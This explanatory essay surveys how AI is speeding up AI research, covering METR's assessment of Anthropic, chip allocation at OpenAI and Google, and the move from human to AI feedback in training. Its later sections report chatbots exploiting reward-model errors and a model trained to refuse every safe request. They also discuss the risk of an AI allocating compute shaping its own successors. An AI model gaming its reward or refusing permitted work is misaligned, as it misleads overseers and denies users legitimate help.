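METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at how fast Anthropic's models improved, instead of inferring it from code. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

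The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analysis choices, such as different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

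Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The benchmarks mostly test work with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to open-ended work.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very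 loose evidence.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Some step always limits the pace, so this can only mean that METR saw none restrictive enough to stop the acceleration. The finding still counts against the view that human checking already sets a hard limit. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so people were still involved in those parts, yet the pace seems to have roughly doubled.

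Outsiders can't check the bottleneck finding. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls the loss of the bottleneck analysis unfortunate but credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all.

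Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Tadepalli's case for more chips

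METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, the chips that produce the finished models, but researchers also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that once agents made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give those researchers more chips for experiments. Counting the extra chips separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

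The argument again uses Greenblatt's formula. If agents make researchers four times as productive and the company gives them four times the computing power, labour contributes a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1, and computing power contributes 4^0.45, or about 1.9. Together they make research four times as fast. Tadepalli divides the credit 55 to 45, so METR's 80% splits into 44% for AI and 36% for research computing power. The other 20% remains unexplained.

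Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, sets out the objections Tadepalli considers. The calculation assumes that the next chip costs no more than the last one, which is probably false because research competes for chips with training and paying customers. If the cost rose steeply, Anthropic would have bought fewer extra chips, and more of the acceleration would be due to AI. To get back to 80%, though, the cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of computing power. Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips into research, but then it would have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a whole year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a company that must think about chips constantly.

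METR and Tadepalli may disagree partly about what to count as AI's contribution. If extra chips became worth buying only because agents could fill them with experiments, METR could reasonably include the effect of those chips. The amount of progress is the same either way, but the two accounts differ on what happens if the supply of chips stops growing. Under Tadepalli's, a large part of the gain would stop growing too. The human work remains under both accounts, and running four times as many experiments also produces four times as many results for people or AI to interpret.

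The division of credit also matters for a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold as requiring progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with the increase plausibly coming from AI rather than from computing power or other inputs. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version also had a central estimate just below two, but described a higher figure as plausible. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the first week of November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it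 might imminently meet the threshold in its policy, and Cotra thought it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### Whether people or chips hold progress back

Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code and report working 12 times as fast, but the models improve only about twice as fast. One possible explanation is that the people who check the work can't keep up.

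But a shortage of chips would produce the same gap. Suppose two companies each have a ten-week research cycle, five weeks of which is work that agents can do. At one company, people spend the other five weeks reading results and approving the next step. At the other, those five weeks go to running experiments on its chips. If the agents' part becomes ten times faster, both cycles shrink to 5.5 weeks and both companies move 1.8 times as fast, so their overall pace doesn't show whether people or chips are the limit.

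Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains the gap mostly by computing power. Models improve through bigger training runs and better methods. If each used to supply half of the improvement and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of improvement to double. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must increase ninefold, the square of the gain in methods. Cotra uses a range of two to three for that gain, which gives a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about tenfold.

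Cotra notes that this closely matches the staff's own figure of 12, but agreement between a rough calculation and an emoji poll is a weak test. The formula also can't identify which input is in short supply. It would give the same numbers if experiments were replaced with hours of human checking and those hours kept growing at their old rate.

Kwa's ceiling allows a slightly better test. If the work other than coding were a strict limit, and agents didn't speed it up, researchers could at most double their output. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then go at most about 1.5 times as fast on the same chips. METR estimates a 1.9-fold pace, with 80% of the increase due to AI, which implies that AI alone brought the pace to about 1.7. That is above the 1.5 ceiling, which would be lower still after allowing for progress from bigger training runs. This is only weak evidence against a strict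 human limit, since METR would also not have been surprised by a total of 1.3. The estimates are easily consistent with a softer limit, where checking slows research without capping its pace.

The staff's comments don't settle the matter either. One of those METR interviewed, whom Barlark quotes, described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Neither of those bottlenecks is review. The employee who gave most of the credit to hiring suggests that human time is still scarce, because new staff would add little if agents could already do their work. Neither remark shows that people are waiting for approvals.

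The most useful data would be a record of waiting times. For each experiment, a company could log when an agent finished, when a person first looked at the result, when somebody approved the next run and when chips became available for it. Human review and approval are limiting the pace if finished work sits unread while approved runs start at once. If approved runs wait days to start, chips are the limit. The company would have to track the improvements that reached the next model, because a long delay to a side project does little to slow overall progress.

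Idle chips would be another sign that people limit the pace of research. Most people don't work at night or on weekends, so if research has to wait for them, chips should run out of worthwhile work at those times. Chips that stay busy would suggest that people aren't the limit, as does OpenAI's report that researchers found other uses for computing power when the company restricted some training in August. But agents can always fill spare chips with experiments of little value, so busy chips don't rule out a human limit.

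A company could get firmer evidence by giving some randomly chosen teams more chips and others more people to check agents' work, then counting how many improvements from each group held up when tested on a larger model. OpenAI already tracks how its researchers spend their time, so it would have some data to start from.

Any of these measures would also need a count of mistakes that people found later. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it has no queue, so the waiting times would look the same as those of a reviewer who is no longer a bottleneck.

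## Deciding which projects get computing power

An agent can write the code for a large experiment overnight, but somebody still has to allocate enough chips to run it. In the spring 2026 interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that OpenAI would not have enough computing power even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

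AI companies don't have enough chips to run every reasonable experiment, and they can't predict results well enough to calculate which ones to run. One large training run can use chips that dozens of smaller projects need. Managers therefore have to approve some projects and refuse others before anyone knows which would work.

### How OpenAI ranks its projects

In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, describes how the company allocates chips. Every one to two months, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. OpenAI had about 500 research staff at the time. Chen wants them to see the company's priorities in how it allocates chips, and says the hardest part is telling a team that OpenAI can't fund its project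 for now. Some researchers try to get chips through "backroom deals" instead of the ranking process.

The ranking is a lot of work for two people. Even ten minutes per project would come to 50 hours, so they could hardly do it every week.

By June 2026, OpenAI's leaders had begun to take a more direct role in allocating chips. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen describes giving large blocks of computing power to three to five bets in each part of the research organisation. Managers also get flexible pools, which they can use to support projects they believe in or to adjust the central allocation. Chen names three main areas: pre-training, where a model picks up general knowledge; reinforcement learning; and alignment together with the rest of post-training. If each area has three to five bets, the leaders make 9 to 15 large decisions instead of 300. The long-term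 research plan stays fairly stable, and Chen uses each allocation round to check whether chips and people are still on the most important work.

A flexible pool of computing power helps a team only if managers are willing to spend it on that team's work. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) describes an earlier arrangement in which OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between. In July 2023, the company had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to Superalignment, a new team created to find ways to control AI more intelligent than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to that share and that executives routinely rejected its flex requests. OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year.

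Kahn's sources thought that when Ilya Sutskever, Superalignment's co-leader, stopped taking part, the team lost the only person with enough political capital to argue for its chips. A faster procedure would not have helped the team, because a quick refusal still stops a project, and more agents wouldn't have helped much either.

Researchers disagree about how open the process is. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a news report from early 2026, quotes an unnamed person who says that research outside the central teams becomes "increasingly political". Chen replies that long-term, foundational research gets most of OpenAI's computing power and includes hundreds of projects that researchers started themselves. Both could be right, since a large total for exploratory research doesn't guarantee any particular researcher a share.

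### Customers, credits and a paused quarter at Google

Google's researchers also compete for computing power with its search business and with outside companies that rent its AI chips, called TPUs. Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher, says in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) that "every TPU has three suitors." Google describes its allocation as a "rigorous, ongoing process" that balances customers' present needs against long-term research. Chen gives much more detail about OpenAI's allocation.

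Google Brain, one of the two laboratories that became Google DeepMind in 2023, used a market instead. Each researcher received credits to buy time on chips, at a price that rose and fell with demand. Some pooled their credits, or used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. In a market like this, a researcher with enough credits can start at once, without waiting for a monthly meeting. But the market spreads chips across many people's interests, whereas a frontier training run needs a huge number of them in one place. Google still has a pool for individual researchers, which shrinks when the company trains a large model.

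Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, recalls that one such run in 2024 led Google to pause some projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work. Later, when Google's Gemini couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game, Dai wanted to improve how the models understand images. He concluded that he couldn't get the chips he needed inside Google and left to start a company. Anna Goldie, who also left to start a company, no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

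These founders have an obvious reason to stress the advantages of leaving. Still, the paused quarter shows how a shortage of chips and a human decision can cause the same delay. Managers chose whose work stopped, but they had to stop somebody's, and deciding faster would not have changed that. Faster decisions could shorten the delay from ten layers of permission, and Google seems to have seen room for improvement there. Google's *Building for our AI future* gives "faster decisions, smarter compute allocation" among the reasons for merging its machine-learning infrastructure teams.

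### The ladder of scale

Companies reduce the risk of giving computing power to a bad idea by trying each idea on a small model first and moving it to a larger one only if it works. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this saves money.

| Rung | Ideas tried | Cost of each test | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 200 | $100,000 | $20 million |
| Medium model | 40 | $1 million | $40 million |
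| Large model | 8 | $10 million | $80 million |
| Main training run | The best few, combined | $100 million | $100 million |

Testing costs $140 million here, while trying all 200 ideas on the large model would cost $2 billion. Testing also costs more than the main run, which fits Chen's remark to Core Memory that exploration uses more of OpenAI's computing power than training the finished model.

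After each test, a person or an automated system has to decide whether the idea advances to the next stage of testing. The gain has to be larger than the random variation between runs, hold up in a larger model, and justify any extra computing power the idea requires. The idea also has to work alongside the other changes that the company plans to make.

Small tests are informative partly because of scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, training data and training compute. Chen told Latent Space that these laws have held across almost ten orders of magnitude. A team can therefore often fit a curve to several small runs and predict how a larger one will perform. But the prediction can fail for a new method, and an idea that helps only large models may be rejected after the first small tests.

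The eight large tests and the main run account for $180 million of the $240 million budget, so a manager who makes only those nine decisions controls three quarters of the spending. A program could make the other 240 decisions with only the remaining $60 million at risk.

### Successive halving

Programs already make many of the lowest-level decisions about computing power. One simple method, **successive halving**, runs many trials briefly, keeps the better half, doubles the computing budget of each remaining trial, and repeats until one is left.

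For example, 16 versions of the same experiment might differ only in their learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Each version would use one chip.

| Round | Trials | Hours each | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The search uses 80 chip-hours, while running all 16 versions for 16 hours would use 256. If the surviving versions continue from where they stopped instead of starting again, the total falls to 48 chip-hours and the search takes 16 hours. The program makes four cuts during the search. If a person had to approve each cut and took 12 hours to respond, the search would take 64 hours, including 48 hours of waiting for approval.

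The method works only if early scores predict later ones. After an hour, it drops a version that has learned slowly, even if that version would have ended up the best. The trials also need a common score. Trials of sixteen learning rates have one, but there is no obvious score for comparing a project about images with one about safety.

A rule that favoured the best early results might have ended a larger project, OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Chen recalls colleagues asking why the company should invest in something else when pre-training and post-training already worked so well. Chen credits Pachocki and Sutskever, among others, with the conviction to continue, and the work led to o1, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. But Chen is describing a success, and research leaders have presumably felt just as strongly about some projects that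 failed.

### When the meeting becomes the delay

A two-day decision takes up about 2% of a 90-day research cycle. If agents and faster experiments shorten the cycle to ten days, the same two-day decision takes up 20%.

Waiting for a scheduled meeting can take far longer than the decision itself. If leaders rank projects every 30 days and an idea is equally likely to be ready on any day, it waits 15 days on average. The table shows the average wait under several schedules, and its share of total time (work plus waiting) for projects that need 10 or 90 days of work.

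| Time between rankings | Average wait | Share of total, 90 days' work | Share of total, 10 days' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 4% | 26% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 14% | 60% |
| 60 days | 30 days | 25% | 75% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 33% | 82% |

An idea that needed a place in the monthly ranking before each of three tests would wait an average of 45 days in total. If a flexible pool let a manager approve the first two tests immediately, only the third would have to wait for the ranking, and the average delay would fall to 15 days.

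Researchers normally find other uses for the chips while they wait for a decision, as they did during the safety restrictions at OpenAI. So a late decision loses the company only the difference in value between the waiting project and whatever is running in its place. If a tenth of the chips are on projects half as useful as the ones in the queue, the company loses 5% of what all its chips could have achieved. If agents produce results so quickly that half the chips are on outdated projects by the next meeting, it loses 25%. The loss is greater when the waiting project would have improved the tools or models that all the other projects use.

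Choosing the wrong priority can waste much more time than choosing slowly. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines in 2026. Three Google DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritise coding. One of them dated many of the mistakes to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. If projects are ranked monthly, the average wait for a ranking is half a month, so a year on the wrong priority is as long as 24 waits. The engineers were anonymous and spoke during a difficult reorganisation, but a Google spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve in coding and agents.

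With more frequent reviews, leaders might have caught the mistake sooner, but they could also have made it worse by moving even more chips towards chat. Another engineer told Nolan that when something at Google is clearly failing, the company usually does a big reorganisation and reallocates computing power.

### Could agents allocate the chips?

Much of the ranking is forecasting, and an AI could plausibly become good at it. It could read the results of all 300 projects every day, whereas Chen and Pachocki review them every month or two. A company could easily test the AI by asking it to predict the results of experiments before they run, then comparing its accuracy with the managers'.

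That test is incomplete because a company learns the results only of the projects it funds. If managers wrongly rejected a good idea, their mistake never appears in the data, and an AI trained on those data would probably repeat it. Giving a small share of the chips to randomly chosen rejected projects would help reveal such mistakes. The company would also have to watch for proposals written to impress the forecaster. Human managers have the same problem, as Chen's backroom deals suggest, but other agents could write thousands of such proposals.

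So far, agents at OpenAI do little of the work of allocating computing power, and planning is a minimal share of their output. But Chen expects models to come up with more of the innovations themselves. An AI that can tell which of its own ideas are promising already has much of the ability needed to decide which projects get chips.

However, forecasts don't settle the largest decisions. A perfect forecaster could tell Brockman how much extra chips would improve the assistant and the problem solver, but not which one OpenAI should prioritize. Google can't use the same chips for research and for its cloud customers, whose contracts are worth more than $460 billion in future revenue, according to The Star. Whether to keep the promise of 20% for Superalignment also didn't depend on experimental results.

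Investors and boards also want someone to answer for the money. An executive who could be dismissed for wasting $100 million on a training run has a reason to be careful. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes "deciding what is worth doing" as a key long-term role for people and adds that automating everything would be dangerous. A company has commercial reasons to say this in public, and competition could still push its leaders to approve an AI's ranking of projects without reading it. But there is a real safety argument for people keeping the decision, because whoever allocates the chips can stop a project by withdrawing them, and an AI with that power would have a say in how its own successors develop.

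The simplest compromise is for people to set the budgets and approve the largest runs while agents allocate the rest. This would cause little delay at present. A two-day decision adds about 2% to the time needed for a 90-day main training run, provided that leaders decide as soon as the run is ready instead of waiting for the next monthly meeting.

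## Preference labels: from weekly human batches to AI feedback

To train a chatbot, developers need a way to judge which answers are good, as well as chips. In 2022, AI companies paid people to compare replies and had to wait for their judgements with each new version. Developers have since handed much of this work to AI models and programs, and the people who remain do different jobs.

### How comparisons become a score

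RLHF starts with preference labels, each recording which of two replies a judge preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected these labels. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply and continued the conversation.

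The training program needs a number for every reply, including replies that nobody has judged. The developer therefore uses the labels to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. The usual method is the **Bradley–Terry model**, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a person prefers A is

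*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a reply's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged.

To fit the scores, the program computes the probability *P* that the reward model gave to the person's choice in each label, then adjusts the model to reduce −log *P*. This value is 0.31 if the preferred reply already leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point, in which case the program makes a bigger correction.

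The developer can then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, using the reward model to score each reply. Developers usually subtract a larger penalty from the score as the chatbot's replies become less like the ones it gave before this training, because the reward model is less reliable on replies unlike those it was trained on.

Nobody reads the replies during this last stage, and a model wrote most of the prompts. Bai and colleagues used 369,000 prompts from the model and 137,000 from their collected conversations. Collecting labels is the step in RLHF that has to wait for people.

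### Why labels go stale

Training changes the chatbot, so its new replies differ from the ones that people judged. For the chatbot that should ask about ambiguous requests, people labeling the first batch compare clumsy questions with wrong guesses and mostly prefer the questions. After training, the chatbot asks a question every time. The developer now needs to know which questions are worth asking, but the old labels contain almost no information about that.

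During training, a chatbot's scores from its reward model can keep rising whether or not people like its replies. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their preference labels in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two models' scores were close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model scored the chatbot higher than the second did because the chatbot had started to benefit from the first model's mistakes.

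In another experiment, Bai and colleagues found that fresh labels helped. They trained one chatbot on about 44,000 comparisons of replies from early models, and a second on the same number of comparisons, split equally among early, improved and latest models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot, so the gain came from newer labels rather than more labels.

Judging also gets harder as replies improve. Anthropic's final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time for the early replies, 70% for the improved ones and 67% for the latest. If people pick the better of two replies with probability *p*, the number of labels needed to be confident about which is better is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − ½)². That number rises 33-fold when *p* falls from 75% to 55%. A company can therefore need more human judgement for each improvement as its models get better.

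### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

For about five weeks, Anthropic retrained its reward models and chatbots roughly once a week and gave the new chatbots to the crowdworkers. This produced 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week.

Meta also worked in weekly rounds, but on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chatbot with RLHF. The average batch held about 101,000 comparisons, 23 times as many as Anthropic's.

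If each comparison takes three minutes, Meta's average batch needs about 5,000 hours of work, which is a 40-hour week for 125 people. With 1,250 people it would take half a day. Hiring more people could therefore make label collection much faster, though Meta would also have to find, instruct and check them all. Meta still couldn't merge the rounds, because nobody can judge the fourth version's replies until the third round of training has produced that version.

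Labelling may well have taken longer than the main training run. The largest Llama 2 model needed 1.7 million chip-hours of initial training, which would take about five weeks on 2,000 chips, while labelling took 14 weeks. The two probably overlapped somewhat, since Meta could practise on smaller or earlier models. Meta also held back one of its four model sizes because it hadn't had time for enough *red teaming*, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour.

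Human-written answers had already started to lose their value as training data. Besides comparing replies, Meta's annotators wrote example answers for the chatbot to imitate. Touvron and colleagues stopped at 27,540 of these, after checking 180 examples and finding that the chatbot's own answers were often as good as the human ones. They moved the effort to comparisons, which could still improve the model.

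The rounds also gave people time to notice mistakes. By reading the third version's output, the team discovered that it had become worse at writing rhyming poems. They trained later versions on the best answers from all earlier rounds, and the problem went away. An automatic process running 20 rounds in a week would need some other way to detect the loss of a skill that its reward model doesn't measure.

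### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's next method, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), replaced the human labels for harmful behaviour with a short list of written principles. One aim was to shorten each iteration by removing the need for new human labels whenever the researchers changed the objective.

The method begins with a chatbot trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the chatbot to find what is harmful in its reply, and it points out the invasion of privacy. When they instruct it to rewrite the reply, it advises against the hacking. They can repeat the critique and rewrite several times, with principles drawn at random. They then train a model to imitate the final rewrites.

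In the reinforcement learning stage, that model writes two replies to each harmful request, and an AI judge chooses the one that better fits a principle. The researchers mix these AI labels with human labels for helpfulness, train a reward model on both, and continue as in ordinary RLHF.

If Anthropic changes its definition of harmful, it can now edit a principle and regenerate the labels instead of briefing crowdworkers and waiting for a new batch. People still wrote roughly ten principles, supplied many of the harmful requests, labelled replies for helpfulness and compared the finished chatbots.

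Crowdworkers preferred the chatbot trained on AI labels for harm to ones trained on human labels. Part of that advantage may come from changed instructions. The workers who produced the earlier labels had rewarded evasive replies, while Anthropic told the later evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. A written principle makes this kind of correction quick, but the crowdworkers' preference doesn't show that the AI judge understood harm better than people did.

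### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels more directly. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They had a large language model judge pairs of replies that people had already judged. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a small chatbot. Human evaluators compared the two chatbots without relying on either reward model.

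| How often evaluators preferred the first | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback over the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback over the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback over human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback in the table is statistically significant. On a third task, avoiding harm, evaluators rated as harmless 88% of replies from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 64% from the starting model.

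Training on AI feedback and training on human feedback both made summaries longer, which people tend to prefer. After a correction for length, the win rate over the starting model fell from 71% to 59% for AI feedback and from 73% to 61% for human feedback. AI labels still did about as well as human ones, but much of the improvement from both came from longer summaries.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. At those prices, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would cost about $85,000 from an AI and $950,000 from people, though Meta's longer conversations would raise both figures. Saving less than a million dollars matters little to a company of that size, but the time saved could matter much more. If an AI judge takes ten seconds to read a pair, reads every pair twice and processes 1,000 pairs at once, it finishes a batch of 100,000 pairs in just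 over half an hour.

That removes the wait for labels, but the reward model still becomes less accurate as the chatbot changes. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a version with no reward model, in which the AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 during training. This version needs no labelling rounds because the judge scores the chatbot's current replies directly. Evaluators preferred its summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same small judge had first labelled data for a reward model.

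People still wrote the AI judge's instructions and evaluated the outcome. Lee and colleagues collected about 18,000 human ratings across their tests, or 300 hours of work at one minute each. A developer that trusts its judge can collect human ratings once at the end instead of after every round. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine and law, where an AI judge's biases could do serious harm.

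### When the policy changes

Another reason for OpenAI to depend less on human labels was that its rules about safe behaviour kept changing, which made labels collected under the old rules obsolete. Annotators also relied on their own preferences where the instructions were incomplete. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of annotators who preferred replies about self-harm that included an American suicide hotline, which is useless to people in other countries.

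OpenAI found a larger mistake only after a full training run, when the model refused every safe request in the test set. OpenAI had asked annotators for varied replies, but hadn't specified how many safe requests should come with an example of a bad refusal. Only a third did, so the reward model's data had three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety labels made up just 1% of that data, but the imbalance still caused the model to refuse too much. The researchers added bad refusals from a list they had written by hand, and trained again.

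Their alternative breaks a policy into simple statements that an AI grader can check, such as whether a reply contains an apology or judges the user. Rules specify which combinations are best for each kind of request. A small program learns how many points each feature should add or subtract, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The training program adds those points to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness.

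Researchers then judged three versions of a model without knowing which was which.

| Training | Replies with no unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score weights the two columns equally, and the rule-based model does much better on it. But the model trained on human labels produced no unsafe replies in this test, and the rule-based model did. A company that considers one unsafe reply worse than five needless refusals could reasonably choose the human labels. The comparison also depends on how well OpenAI had instructed its annotators, as the failed first run shows.

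By using rules, OpenAI avoids collecting labels again after each policy change. Mu and colleagues describe human labelling as involving weekly audits of annotators' work, new instructions, and sometimes discarded data, whereas a corrected rule applies to everything at once. The researchers still labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader. They also assumed that the people responsible had already agreed on the policy, a step that requires human authority.

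The method also needed an accurate grader. The smallest model that Mu and colleagues tried judged about 44% of the statements correctly, and the largest about 94%. They expected the method to be harder to apply to something like essay quality, which doesn't break down into easy yes-or-no statements.

### Rewards that a program can compute

For some tasks, developers don't need a judge's opinion. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model on maths, coding and logic problems with known answers or tests. A program compared the final answer with the correct one or ran the code. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but nobody labelled the reasoning.

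In each training step, R1-Zero attempted 32 questions 16 times each. Over 10,400 steps, the program scored about 5.3 million attempts. A person who spent a minute on each attempt would need about 44 working years. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This removes the wait for labels. It also removes the need for new rounds of labeling as the model changes, because the right answer to a problem stays the same. People still have to write problems with reliable answers, but they had already written many for exams and competitions.

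R1-Zero was hard to read, though, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of conversational, readable reasoning. It also added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance but matched what people prefer. Scoring correct answers without people had not covered what readers like, so for general helpfulness DeepSeek went back to a reward model, trained on 66,000 pairs that another DeepSeek model had judged.

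### Errors that the judge passes on

An AI judge can prefer a reply for bad reasons, such as the order in which the replies appear. Lee and colleagues showed their judges each pair twice, in opposite orders. The largest judge chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest for 56%. Averaging the two answers cancels this bias. DeepSeek asked its judge four times in random order, kept only the pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of winning and losing replies.

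Other biases affect a reply whichever position it appears in. Suppose people have no preference between long and short answers, but an AI judge chooses the longer one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on the judge's labels will learn to score long answers about 0.4 points higher. A million more labels from the same judge would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

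*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review from April 2026, treats AI feedback as a biased estimate of the probability that a person prefers one reply to another. It describes recent work on combining many cheap AI labels with a few good human ones, with mathematical guarantees for recovering what people prefer. For example, suppose an AI labels 100,000 pairs of replies and people judge 1,000 of the same pairs. If the AI chose the longer reply in 60% of those 1,000 pairs and people chose it in 50%, the developer can estimate the AI's bias toward length and subtract it. At three minutes each, the human judgements take 50 hours of work, which 25 people could finish in two hours. The correction works only for biases that somebody thought to measure, and the developer has to repeat it when the chatbot starts writing differently.

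Reinforcement learning amplifies a judge's small errors because it finds and reinforces replies that exploit them. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies happen to contain a trick that gets full marks from the judge. If the chatbot makes 16 attempts at each question, as R1 did, at least one attempt will contain the trick for about 15% of questions. Training then makes the trick more common in later rounds. A judge that is right 99% of the time on an ordinary test can therefore be a poor target for training.

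DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. In R1's final training stage, it used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since more steps could lead the model to exploit those rewards. An imperfect reward model limits how long a company can usefully train, even when the labels arrive instantly. A better reward model or fresh human labels would allow longer training.

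Human judges have similar weaknesses. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, and agreed with the company's own researchers only about 63% of the time. A reward model trained on their labels scored a confident, subtly wrong account of American elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". AI feedback should therefore be compared with these flawed human labels, and it is much faster to collect.

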